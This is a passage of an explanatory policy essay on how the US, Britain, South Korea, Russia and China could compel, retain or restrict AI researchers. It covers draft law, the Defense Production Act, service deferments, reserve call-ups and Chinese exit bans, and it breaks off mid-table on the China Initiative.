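Immigration and security officials can stop researchers from working. A government might also want to make researchers work for it, or keep them in jobs they want to leave. No American law currently lets the president do either to an ordinary civilian. Congress could pass one, and it has previously authorized a draft specifically for doctors. South Korea and Russia get some of the same effect by excusing technical workers from military service while they stay in an approved job.

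### Who would be in an American draft

The U.S. Code's *§ 3802. Registration* requires almost every man aged 18 to 25 who lives in the United States to register for a possible draft, including green-card holders. The Selective Service System, which would run a draft, tells undocumented men to register too. Men on temporary visas such as the H-1B are exempt while they keep their lawful status.

The draft covers almost the opposite group from the one most exposed to immigration officials. A 24-year-old engineer born in Ohio has to register, but his Indian colleague on a student visa doesn't have to unless he gets a green card before he turns 26. The exemption for visa holders like him dates only from 1971. In 1951 Congress extended the duty to all men in the country, and it could do so again.

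Women have never had to register, and men normally stop being liable at 26, when many future researchers are still working on their doctorates. The present system would therefore miss most of the people who lead research at a frontier laboratory, regardless of citizenship.

A man who fails to register with the Selective Service System can be imprisoned for up to five years, though prosecutions are rare. He may also have trouble becoming a citizen, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (2021) lists denial of a security clearance among the possible consequences. An engineer who didn't register at 19 might find this an obstacle at 35, when his company wants to put him on classified work.

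In December 2025 Congress required the Selective Service System to register men for the draft automatically, using other agencies' records, starting December 18, 2026. The agency sent a proposed rule to the White House on March 30, 2026, and withdrew it on July 23 without explanation. El Cronista's *Automatic draft registration is set to start next month* reports that the agency had not submitted a replacement by November, and that neither the House nor the Senate version of the next defense bill would postpone the change. Until the agency acts, men must still register themselves.

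Selective Service will probably miss the deadline for automatic draft registration or start without everything it needs. Hasbrouck's *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* (2026) points out that new registration forms alone require 60 days of public comment and then another 30. Hasbrouck thinks the agency withdrew the rules because the White House feared that visible steps towards a draft would increase opposition to the war with Iran. He is not a neutral source, having gone to prison in the 1980s for organizing resistance to registration, but the government has offered no other explanation.

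Automatic registration would do little to help officials find AI researchers, because the current form does not record a man's skills. It records his name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, according to Khan in *Eligible men will soon be automatically registered for military draft*.

### What Congress would have to pass

The US government issued its last draft calls in December 1972, and its authority to induct people expired on June 30, 1973. To restore that authority, Congress would have to amend the Military Selective Service Act, and the president would have to sign the bill. The Selective Service System would then draw birthdays in a lottery, starting with men who turn 20 that year.

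A lottery would be a poor way to obtain AI researchers. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 of them, including 60 men young enough to be liable for the draft. If the draft took one registered man in ten, the laboratory would lose about six people, selected at random.

The government would need a draft by skill to reach the people it wanted. Congress has already ordered a standby plan of this kind for health workers. Responsible Statecraft's *Selective Service war gaming a 'special skills' draft* explains that regulations proposed in 1989 would cover men and women under 45 in 57 occupations, from dietitians to people who repair medical equipment. Only Congress can activate the plan, and it has not done so.

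The plan has a precedent in the Doctor Draft of 1950, which let the government call up doctors, dentists and related specialists as old as 50 for up to 21 months. Members of the military reserve were exempt, and doctors who volunteered received extra pay. A doctor who waited for his draft notice risked serving as an enlisted man instead of an officer. From 1954 the Pentagon also ran the Berry Plan, which let doctors finish their training before they served. The Congressional Research Service reports that about two-thirds of the physicians who served between 1950 and 1973 came through the draft or the Berry Plan. Many of them had technically volunteered, but did so because being drafted would have been worse.

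One of these doctors, the psychiatrist Stanley Orloff, refused to tell the Army whether he had been a Communist. The Army denied him a commission and at first made him a laboratory technician. He asked the courts to release him. In *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), the Supreme Court refused to review his duties or order the Army to make him an officer. By then the Army had moved him to medical work. A drafted AI researcher who quarrelled with his commanders could likewise be given work that doesn't use his skills, and a court would be unlikely to intervene.

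In January 2026 the Selective Service System rehearsed a broader draft of people with particular skills, according to documents that Responsible Statecraft obtained. The scenario was a war that began with a blockade, apparently of Taiwan by China. The first people called up might include cybersecurity specialists, robotics technicians and computer network technicians, along with welders, divers and linguists. A retired Army officer thought the list looked like the skills needed to expand the Navy. The list did not include machine-learning researchers, but the agency could easily add them because the list has no legal force.

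A national commission on military and civilian service had already considered a wider skills draft and voted it down. Its members doubted that such a draft would be fair or that Congress would accept it. An AI draft would also make it hard to identify the people eligible for service. The government can find doctors and nurses through their licences, but nobody needs a licence to train a model, so officials would have to rely on company payrolls, publications or online profiles. An engineer who expected a draft could change his job title to avoid being identified.

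Congress would therefore have to restore the power to induct, raise the age limit, probably include women, and decide who counts as an AI researcher and whether to draft those on temporary visas. In a major war it might do all this within weeks. In peacetime, researchers and their employers would oppose the bill, as would anyone who thought cybersecurity specialists might be drafted next.

### What the Thirteenth Amendment allows

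The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for crime. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), Jake Butler relied on it to challenge a Florida law that required able-bodied men to work on the roads for up to six days a year, send a substitute or pay three dollars. The Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that the amendment was aimed at forced labour similar to slavery and did not end the duties that people owe the state, such as jury and army service.

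Two years later, in *Arver v. United States*, the Court unanimously upheld the draft for World War I. It reasoned that the power to raise armies would mean little if Congress could not compel anyone to join. The justices dismissed the Thirteenth Amendment argument in a single paragraph, saying they could not see how requiring a citizen to perform his "supreme and noble duty" amounted to servitude.

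Under these decisions, courts would almost certainly uphold a law that drafted AI researchers into the Army. The decisions offer much less support for a law ordering civilians to work for OpenAI, because *Butler* concerned a few days of public roadwork and *Arver* concerned soldiers. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Court struck down another Florida law, which made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then not do the work. It observed that the right to change employers is a worker's main defense against harsh treatment.

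A government lawyer could argue that modern war depends on laboratories as much as on infantry, and that Congress may therefore direct civilian labour under the same power it uses to conscript soldiers. During World War II, courts accepted that conscientious objectors could be made to do unpaid civilian work, but those men were already liable for military service and did the work as an alternative to it. A cautious government would induct a researcher into the military first and then assign him to a laboratory, as the Army did in 1943.

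### The Defense Production Act and the people who do the work

The government has stronger powers over companies. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to accept an order he considers necessary for national defense and to fill it before its other work. But 50 U.S.C. 4511 excludes "contracts of employment" from this power. The Pentagon could use it to order a model from a laboratory, but not to make an engineer help build one. If she resigned, the laboratory would still have to fill the order and find somebody else to do her work.

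This limit would have mattered if Hegseth had carried out his February 2026 threat to use the Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. Amodei replied that calling the company a supply-chain risk contradicted calling its product essential. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation, so no court had to decide whether the Act covered his demand.

The answer might have depended on what he wanted Anthropic to do. If he only wanted the existing model under a contract without the restrictions, the company could have complied without much new engineering work. Anthropic could still have argued that it did not sell Claude on those terms. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. The government could have replied that the Act also lets the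 president allocate materials, services and facilities, and that this power goes further than the regulations.

A demand for a retrained model would have depended much more on the staff. Removing a refusal that training has built into a model takes skilled work, and checking that the result is reliable takes more. An executive who wilfully disobeyed an order under the Act could go to prison for up to a year. The engineers could have quit, because the Act does not compel them to work. But a researcher on an H-1B would then have had 60 days to find another sponsor, which might have made her hesitate to leave.

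### Rossi Lomanitz and the soldiers at Los Alamos

In the summer of 1943, Rossi Lomanitz, a 21-year-old physicist, was working on separating uranium for the atomic bomb at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. He had studied under Oppenheimer, had left-wing friends and had helped organize a union for scientists. Army security officers suspected him of Communist ties. At the end of July, the laboratory's director, Ernest Lawrence, promoted him. A few days later, Lomanitz learned that he had lost his draft deferment.

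Lawrence protested, and Oppenheimer telegraphed Washington that the Army was making a serious mistake. Lomanitz looked for other war work that might restore his deferment, but every offer fell through, and the Army inducted him that autumn. Bird and Sherwin, in their biography of Oppenheimer, attribute this to the security officers, who wanted him out of the laboratory.

The officers had some reason to worry, because Soviet agents were looking for sources among the Berkeley physicists. But they never had to prove a case against Lomanitz. A healthy man of his age was liable to serve unless the government excused him, so officials only had to stop excusing him. To outsiders, his induction looked like that of millions of other young men. His employer, Lawrence, was one of the most influential scientists in the country, but his support did not help.

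In October 1967, during the Vietnam War, Lewis Hershey, the general who ran the Selective Service System, encouraged local draft boards to reclassify men who obstructed the draft or military recruiting. David Gutknecht, who had left his draft papers at the feet of a federal marshal in Minneapolis, soon received an order to report for induction. In *Gutknecht v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court held that Congress had never authorized the agency to speed up a man's induction as a punishment.

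That ruling would help a researcher whose draft board openly punished him for protesting. It would do less for someone like Lomanitz, whose board could say his work was no longer essential. Congress had also barred most draft lawsuits before induction. A man who thought his board had misclassified him usually had to join the Army and then ask a court for release, or refuse to join and raise the error at his criminal trial. Gutknecht had already received a four-year prison sentence when the Supreme Court ruled for him.

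The draft took Lomanitz out of one nuclear laboratory, but the Army also used it to staff others. In May 1943 it created the Special Engineer Detachment for soldiers with scientific training or technical skills. About 1,800 of them were at Los Alamos by 1945. They worked alongside civilians in a laboratory run by the University of California, but they lived in barracks, received soldiers' pay, and for a time had to exercise before breakfast. One of them, Val Fitch, later won a Nobel Prize in physics.

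The detachment shows that conscripts can do advanced research, at least in a war most of them wanted to win. It is also a legally safe model for a government, since *Arver* plainly covers soldiers and the Army decides where they work. But the Army's control over soldiers' movements did not ensure their loyalty. David Greenglass, a machinist in the detachment, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

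### Ordering civilians to stay at work

Britain went further during the war and controlled civilian workers too. In May 1940 Parliament gave the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, the power to direct anyone to do any work he specified. Bevin had led the country's largest trade union and preferred to persuade people where he could. From March 1941 he relied heavily on Essential Work Orders. Workers in a business covered by an order could not leave without an official's permission, and their employer needed permission to dismiss them, except for serious misconduct.

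The employer also had to guarantee a minimum wage and provide acceptable working conditions. Either side could appeal to a local board. By 1944 the orders covered more than eight million people. The ministry kept a separate register of scientists and engineers, and the novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow helped decide where they were most needed.

A modern order of this kind could have some appeal for an AI laboratory because it would keep competitors from poaching staff. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers, however, would lose their main source of bargaining power with their employer. British workers accepted this in return for protection against dismissal and a guaranteed minimum wage, at a time when the Labour Party was in government and a German invasion was a real possibility. The wage guarantee would matter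 less to a researcher earning several million dollars a year.

President Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944 and again a year later. The House passed a bill in February 1945 that would have required men aged 18 to 45 to take or stay in essential jobs. The Senate preferred a weaker version, and on April 3 it rejected the compromise by 46 votes to 29. Unions and employers had opposed a labour draft, and Germany was close to defeat.

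A narrower bill to draft nurses had passed the House in March by 347 votes to 42 and then died in the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, some opponents argued that drafting people by occupation was unconstitutional. The Doctor Draft five years later suggests that this objection was weaker than they hoped. The failure of the broader bill is more telling, because Congress refused to let officials assign civilians to jobs even during a war in which more than ten million people were drafted into the armed forces. A president who wanted that power over AI researchers would need an emergency that frightened Congress at least as much as that war did.

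### South Korea's research exemption

Deferment gives a government a gentler way to keep someone in a job. In a 1965 memorandum, the American Selective Service System called this "channeling" and described how the threat of the draft pushed young men into science, engineering and teaching. An unnamed official used the same word to The Intercept (2026), saying the purpose of automatic registration was "effective manpower generation, channeling, management, and surveillance". One anonymous remark does not establish that the government plans to use deferment this way, and the United States currently has no draft, so it has no deferments to offer.

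South Korea requires able-bodied men to serve, normally for 18 months if they join the Army. A man with a master's degree in science or engineering can instead spend 36 months as a researcher at an approved company or institute, after a few weeks of basic training. Doctoral students have a separate route that combines their studies with a period of research work. In 2019 the government decided to cut the number of places in stages from 2,500 a year to 2,200, including 1,000 for doctoral students.

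The researcher is paid and lives at home, but he cannot easily change jobs. He generally has to wait 18 months before moving, and then he needs official approval and another approved employer. If he quits or the company dismisses him, he can lose his place and have to do ordinary service, with only partial credit for the time he has worked. A researcher who falls out with the founder of his AI start-up after ten months would generally have to stay another eight months before he could seek a move, or leave and risk having to serve in the Army.

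The employer holds most of this power day to day, as with an H-1B. But the government decides which companies may take part and how many researchers they get, so it could also pressure the company. There is no well-known case of Seoul using the scheme to silence a researcher or win a dispute with an AI firm. The main argument has been over numbers. In 2016 the Defense Ministry proposed abolishing the scheme because the country was running short of young men, but the government kept it after universities and science students objected strongly.

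South Korea also has some hold over men who work abroad. From the age of 25, those who have not done their military service generally need official permission to stay overseas. A Korean engineer at a laboratory in San Francisco may therefore depend on the US government for his visa and on the South Korean government for permission to stay abroad.

### Russia's exemption for IT workers

In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia offered IT workers a deferment from ordinary conscription, which then applied to men aged 18 to 27. Applicants needed a relevant degree and generally had to have worked for an accredited company for at least 11 of the previous 12 months, though new graduates could qualify without this work history. Employers submitted applicants' names, and a man who left his accredited employer lost the deferment unless he qualified again elsewhere.

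A second exemption followed in September, when President Putin ordered the mobilization of reservists. Two days after the order, the Defense Ministry, which had given the target as 300,000 men, announced that it would not call up certain specialists in IT, telecommunications, banking and the media. To qualify, an IT worker needed a degree in one of the 195 subjects on the digital ministry's list and a full-time job at an accredited company, which had to put his name forward.

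Many programmers left without waiting to see whether this would work. In December 2022 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left the country that year and not returned. Some had gone before the mobilization because they opposed the war or their foreign employers had moved them. But programmers had good reason to doubt the promise, since it depended on their employers' paperwork and on recruitment offices checking the right list.

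The exemption still gave those who stayed a strong reason to remain with an accredited company, and gave the company a reason to keep its accreditation. Leaving the job could mean going to the front, a far more serious threat than losing a bonus or a visa. The exemption also let Russia keep its banks and telephone networks running, and it was much easier to administer than assigning hundreds of thousands of programmers to jobs, because employers did most of the selection.

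If Congress revived the American draft, the president could offer similar deferments without much new legislation. The Military Selective Service Act already lets him defer men whose research is necessary to the national interest, provided officials judge each man individually. A man who accepts a deferment remains liable for service until he is 35, whereas liability otherwise ends at 26. A 24-year-old AI researcher could therefore avoid immediate service but give officials leverage over him for eleven years.

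### Detachment 201

American officials have so far asked AI experts to volunteer. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer at OpenAI.

The four agreed to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year, partly from home. They took the officer's oath and agreed to a fitness test and a shorter training course than usual. The Army said it would keep them away from work that could benefit their companies. Critics worried that the arrangement would give technology firms influence over the Army, which is at least as likely as the Army gaining influence over the firms.

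These volunteers can later be compelled to serve. In a national emergency he declares himself, the president can order members of the Ready Reserve, the reservists most readily available for call-up, to active duty for up to 24 months. If Congress declares a war or an emergency, reservists can be required to serve until six months after it ends. A reserve officer can ask to resign, but the Army does not have to agree at once. The 120 hours a year are what the Army expects of the four men in normal times, not a legal limit on what it can require.

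Courts are very reluctant to interfere in military assignments, as Orloff discovered. They might therefore do little for a chief technology officer who was sent to a supply depot for two years because his company had criticized the Pentagon. That would be a strange use of the power, and he could draw on wealthy friends and access to journalists. Military law also forbids officers to use contemptuous words about the president, though it applies to reservists only at certain times, mainly when they are on duty. A laboratory that encouraged dozens of its researchers to accept commissions would give the government a power over them that it does not have over other civilians.

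### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

The presidential memorandum that offers companies help with personnel vetting also calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The White House gave the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, until October 3, 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" it. No agency appears to have announced a launch by early December, although officials could have met the deadline by starting to plan.

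The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* calls the pool's future members "top non-governmental experts". As described, the pool would consist of people who have agreed to help. The memorandum puts a civilian agency in charge and creates no power to conscript anyone. It does not specify how many members there will be, what they will earn or whether they will have to respond when called.

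In a similar but more detailed proposal from LawAI, reserve members would pass their checks in advance, train together and join the government for short periods during a crisis. They would be paid and have job protection like that of military reservists. Currently, even the faster ways of hiring outside experts routinely take three to six months, and one programme that lets organizations share the cost of lending staff excludes for-profit companies.

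Another obstacle is that many researchers at frontier laboratories hold shares or options in their employer, which could create a conflict of interest if they advised the government on AI. Few would sell a large stake for three weeks of public service. Their employers might also refuse to release them, because a crisis serious enough to need outside experts would probably keep the laboratory's own security team busy.

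The government could not normally compel civilian members of the reserve to serve. A federal employee can resign, and American courts do not order people to perform personal service contracts. If a member refused a call, the government could drop her and perhaps reclaim money it had paid her. It would have more influence if she had obtained a security clearance through the reserve and wanted to keep it.

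The reserve could become more important if Congress ever considered a draft by skill, because it would give officials a vetted list of people who can do the work. That might discourage some researchers from joining, but it could equally encourage them. The Doctor Draft spared doctors who were already in the military reserve, so a researcher who expected conscription might well volunteer early for the reserve to get better hours.

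### The four tests

| Official act | Which key staff it reaches | How fast it acts | Can it single out one person? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviving the lottery draft | Men under 26, except those on temporary visas | Over months, after Congress acts | No | Mostly after an induction order |
| Drafting AI researchers by skill | Whoever Congress includes | Over months, after Congress acts | Not openly, but officials could choose whom to defer | Mostly after an induction order |
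| Ordering a company to supply a model | No one directly | Within days or weeks | No | Yes, if the company sues |
| Ending a deferment | Excused men of military age, in countries with a draft | Within days or weeks | Yes | Depends on the country, and often only after induction |
| Calling up a reserve officer | The few who have accepted commissions | Within days or weeks | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Calling on the Strategic Reserve | Its volunteers | Unknown | Yes, but she can refuse | There would be little to review |

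In the United States, any form of compulsion that would reach many AI researchers needs a new law, and the public debate over that law would give them time to object or leave. The danger would increase once a draft existed, because officials could then draft a troublesome engineer, as they did Lomanitz, simply by deciding that his work was no longer essential.

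## China's hold on AI researchers at home and abroad

The Chinese government can stop its leading AI researchers from going abroad. This gives officials leverage over citizens who want to travel, which they use mainly on the people they consider most valuable. A researcher does not escape these restrictions by moving from Alibaba to DeepSeek, because officials single out individuals as well as companies. In the United States, officials have leverage over foreigners who want to stay, and the most exposed are usually junior.

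### From advice to approval

In early 2025, Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not forbid them to go, according to a Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* lists fears of data leaks, technology theft and poaching as the reported reasons. Some engineers at private firms also had to report foreign trips to the authorities, though they did not always need permission.

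At about the same time, The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had been asked to surrender their passports (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*). State employers have done this to senior officials for years. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reports that the practice has spread to lower-level staff at schools, universities and hospitals, who need official approval to get their passports back. The authorities say this prevents corruption and leaks of state secrets. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully, but an engineer at a private company who complained may well be objecting to something officials wanted.

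In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that selected people at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms now needed approval before any trip abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times' copy of the report, lists researchers, executives and start-up founders among those affected. Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer, so a junior researcher who knows how to train a model cheaply might need permission when her department head does not.

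In September the authorities extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). It is unclear whether this applies to the families of everyone on the list, or to any ordinary researcher's family. Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more. One likely purpose is to prevent families from settling abroad first and the employee from joining them later, but no official has said so.

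Both Bloomberg reports rest on unnamed sources. The industry ministry did not respond to requests for comment on either report, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond on the first. The government has published no list, criteria or application procedure. The reports are broadly believable because China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers, but nobody outside the system knows even roughly how many people are on the list.

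### The entry-exit rules of September 2026

Better evidence exists for a separate set of rules, State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on September 15. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), from a newsletter on China, gives the Chinese text of the main articles with an English translation. Article 4 lets officials bar a Chinese citizen from leaving in three situations:

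| What the citizen has done | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for passport fraud or an illegal border crossing | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years |
| Broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the government of the citizen's home province after Chinese diplomats or others verify the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
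| Broken rules such as those on technology exports, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Commerce Ministry or another central department | No fixed limit |

The third situation matters most to AI staff in China. Song and Guan (2026), in an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, stress that officials must find a violation and cannot ban someone merely because of her job or employer. The National Immigration Administration similarly told a state newspaper that the rules would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

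This reassurance covers only the new order. The Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 already lets central departments stop any citizen who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving the country, without first finding a violation. They could still stop an engineer who has broken no export rule.

The authority that imposes an exit ban normally has to give the citizen written notice of the facts, the reasons and how to challenge it. Under China's general administrative law, someone banned by a ministry can ask the same ministry to reconsider, and then either sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling. But Article 6 of the order lets officials withhold notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warns in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security*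 (2026) that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily lose these protections. A researcher might first learn of her ban at the airport, where border officers may tell her only what the authority that imposed it allows. Even with full notice, a researcher who sued would be asking a court under Communist Party leadership to overrule a ministry on national security.

The travel approvals that Bloomberg described are even harder to challenge because they have no published legal basis. Song and Guan distinguish an employer's approval procedure from a formal exit ban, which border officers can enforce only after an authority has imposed it. In theory, a researcher who has her passport could leave without her company's permission, but this would be a considerable risk because the authority could ban her without telling her.

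Global Times compares the rules with American law, which lets the State Department refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad seriously damage national security. The comparison has some merit. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the State Department's decision to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's agents. But an American engineer at OpenAI does not need the government's approval to go on holiday in Japan, however important her work is.

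### How export controls could widen the bans

The number of engineers who risk a ban depends on what counts as a controlled technology. China has restricted exports of some algorithms since 2020. On October 16, 2026, the Commerce Ministry proposed 40 additions to its catalogue, 23 of them in AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry says it wants to keep the technology safe and under human control, and cites the danger of attacks on infrastructure.

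ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the proposal would require a licence to export the weights, source code and training methods of the most advanced models. A model would qualify if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. By October 20, no Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, but four had reached the parameter threshold. The controls would not cover anything already public.

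Most of what remains secret is in engineers' heads. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether even a conversation could transfer controlled technology, and to review the position of staff who plan to join a foreign competitor. If the proposal takes effect, an engineer who explains her old team's training methods to a new employer in London may break the export rules. If officials also think this might endanger technological security, they could stop her from leaving China the next time she visits.

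### What Article 7 requires of a citizen abroad

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law". They must also keep secret what they learn about that work, and the state promises to protect those who help. The Pentagon relied on this law when it told a court that Anthropic's Chinese employees were a security risk.

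It is disputed whether Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges a Chinese researcher in San Francisco to spy. The article applies to "citizens" without limiting the duty to those in China, and Article 10 allows intelligence agencies to operate abroad. Murray Scot Tanner argued in Lawfare in 2017 that the law shifted citizens' duties from defending against foreign spies towards helping China's own. On this reading, Chinese law would allow an intelligence officer to ask the researcher for her employer's model weights.

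Those who read it more narrowly emphasize the phrase "in accordance with the law" and Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect people's rights. The law also sets no specific penalty for declining to help. Under Article 28, people who obstruct intelligence officers face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases, but the article does not specify whether simply refusing to help is obstruction. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued in an opinion for Huawei that the law did not reach the company's foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that the wording offers little protection where no independent court can hold the state to it.

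Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center has argued that the dispute over the text of Article 7 matters much less than people think, because the Chinese government could pressure citizens without any such law. He is probably right. A Chinese court can't easily punish a researcher for refusing while she remains in California, but officials can visit her parents whether or not the article applies to her. The article is therefore weak evidence against any particular employee. It covers every Chinese citizen, including the many who have never heard from an intelligence officer.

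Article 7 also applies to some people whom US export controls do not treat as foreign persons, such as a Chinese engineer with a green card, who is still a Chinese citizen. If she becomes a US citizen, she automatically loses her Chinese nationality and the duty no longer applies on its face, though officials can still pressure her parents.

### What is known about pressure through relatives

Chinese authorities have used relatives to put pressure on people abroad, but the clearest cases don't involve AI. In 2018 they stopped two American siblings, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from leaving China, apparently to make their father return and face fraud charges. The siblings could not go home until 2021. In 2017, people working for the Chinese government flew the elderly father of a former Chinese official from China to New Jersey, where the official was living, to persuade the official to go back.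 In 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over that campaign.

Students have described milder pressure. Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from mainland China and Hong Kong for a 2024 report on Chinese students in Europe and North America. Some said that police had contacted or threatened their parents after the students joined protests abroad. The interviews are good evidence that this happens, but they can't establish how often, because the sample was small and not random.

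Some students also have a financial tie to China. The China Scholarship Council, a government body that pays for study abroad, generally requires its students to return and work in China for two years. If a student breaks the agreement, a guarantor, often a relative, can become liable for the money. A doctoral student who is offered a job at a laboratory in California therefore has reason to worry about her family's savings. Scholarships in many countries carry a similar condition, and it does not oblige anyone to collect information.

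Chinese intelligence officers have sought out Chinese-born engineers in the United States. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk at a university in Nanjing in 2017, then asked him for more technical information. Xu also had Ji Chaoqun, a student in Chicago, collect background reports on eight naturalized Americans, most of them scientists or engineers. US juries convicted both Xu and Ji. Xu began by flattering the GE engineer and covering his expenses, and the trial evidence did not depend on threats to the engineer's family.

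There appears to be no public case of the Chinese government threatening someone's relative to get secrets from a frontier AI laboratory. Prosecutors did not claim that Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, acted to protect his parents. In 2025 the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, alleged that some Chinese students were passing on information about AI research under pressure, but it relied heavily on anonymous interviews. Victims have an obvious reason to keep quiet, so the absence of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. It is reasonable to infer that such pressure could work on an AI researcher, but much less reasonable to assume that a particular researcher is already being coerced.

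### A researcher exposed to both governments

A Chinese consulate could put a researcher's American job at risk by delaying her passport renewal. A hypothetical Chinese engineer trains models at a laboratory in San Francisco on an H-1B, and her passport expires in 2027. US officials decide whether she can stay, but she needs a valid passport when she applies to extend her status, and only China can renew it.

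Suppose her father falls ill and she flies home. A Chinese official asks what she has told her new employer about Alibaba's methods, and after a week trusts her enough to let her leave. Back in San Francisco, her employer's security team asks whether she had any contact with the Chinese government. If she tells them about the questioning, they will trust her less and may move her away from the model weights. If she says nothing and they find out, she may lose her job.

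Chinese officials have the same worry about the United States. When they advised against US travel in 2025, they assumed that Chinese researchers might give away secrets there, and an engineer whose visa depends on the US government is easy to question. Both governments reasonably fear the other's leverage and respond by increasing their own. Qian Xuesen was in a similar position in the 1950s.

She could reduce her exposure by becoming an American citizen, but that might take ten years or more, and she would still not be entirely safe in China. Human Rights Watch reports that in July 2025 the authorities stopped a US government employee and a Wells Fargo banker from leaving, though neither faced criminal charges.

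### What analysts expect China to lose

Bloomberg warned in May that the approval system might push engineers with global ambitions to go abroad earlier in their careers. A doctoral student in Beijing who is not yet important enough for the list can still take a job in Zurich. If she waits five years and leads a successful project, she may need permission to go on holiday. The rule is meant to keep the best people in China, but it could lead some of them to leave before anyone knows how good they are.

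China's travel restrictions may also discourage researchers abroad from returning. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that China had done a "very good job" of attracting talent back, but "it now seems these might be one way journeys". He was not surprised by the restrictions, given the salaries that American companies offer. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than China's limits on moving money. According to Prior, she said companies cannot easily replace an engineer who can't board a plane.

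There is little evidence yet that any of this has happened. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reported in June that a growing number of AI researchers were going back to China. Most of them must have decided before the approval requirement became public in May, so their return is weak evidence of its effect. The Carnegie Endowment's conference figures stop in 2025, before the requirement became public. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that ByteDance was offering its AI staff special stock options to keep them from leaving, but it was competing with other Chinese companies as well as American ones.

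The travel controls may also do little damage. DeepSeek and its competitors offer frontier AI work that doesn't require a US visa, and a researcher with a good salary and a family in Hangzhou may not mind filling in a form before travelling to a conference. The damage would be greater if officials began refusing many trips, but nobody has published a refusal rate.

### The four tests

| Official act | Which key staff it reaches | How fast it acts | Can it single out one person? | Can a court review it? |
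|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring approval for travel | Selected researchers in China, and some executives' families | As soon as someone plans a trip | Yes | No known route |
| Having an employer hold passports | Staff whom the employer or officials choose | At once | Yes | In theory, if the employee dares to complain |
| Imposing an exit ban | Chinese citizens in China, including those visiting from abroad | At once, sometimes without warning | Yes | In principle, but rarely with much hope |
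| Refusing or delaying a passport abroad | Chinese citizens whose passports are expiring | Over months | Yes | Only in China |
| Pressing relatives in China | Researchers abroad with family there, whatever their citizenship | Within days | Yes | Hardly ever |

These measures give the state strong leverage over individual researchers but less over the companies that employ them in China. A researcher who cannot leave Hangzhou can still do her job, and her employer may welcome the restriction because it makes her harder for OpenAI to recruit. The risk is greater for an American laboratory, because an engineer who goes home to China for a funeral may not be allowed to leave again.

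## How staff and companies resist, and what the pressure costs the state

A threat to someone's visa or clearance helps a government only if that person or their employer behaves differently as a result. The most likely change is that people keep quiet, which is hard to measure because no one records when a researcher decides not to sign a letter.

### What fear did to scientists of Chinese origin

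The best-studied case is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. In practice it mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin, often for not telling US funding agencies about their links with Chinese institutions. By 2022 the government had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen. One was Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, whose research group broke up after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later.

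*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The journal *PNAS* published it in 2023.

| What respondents said | Share |
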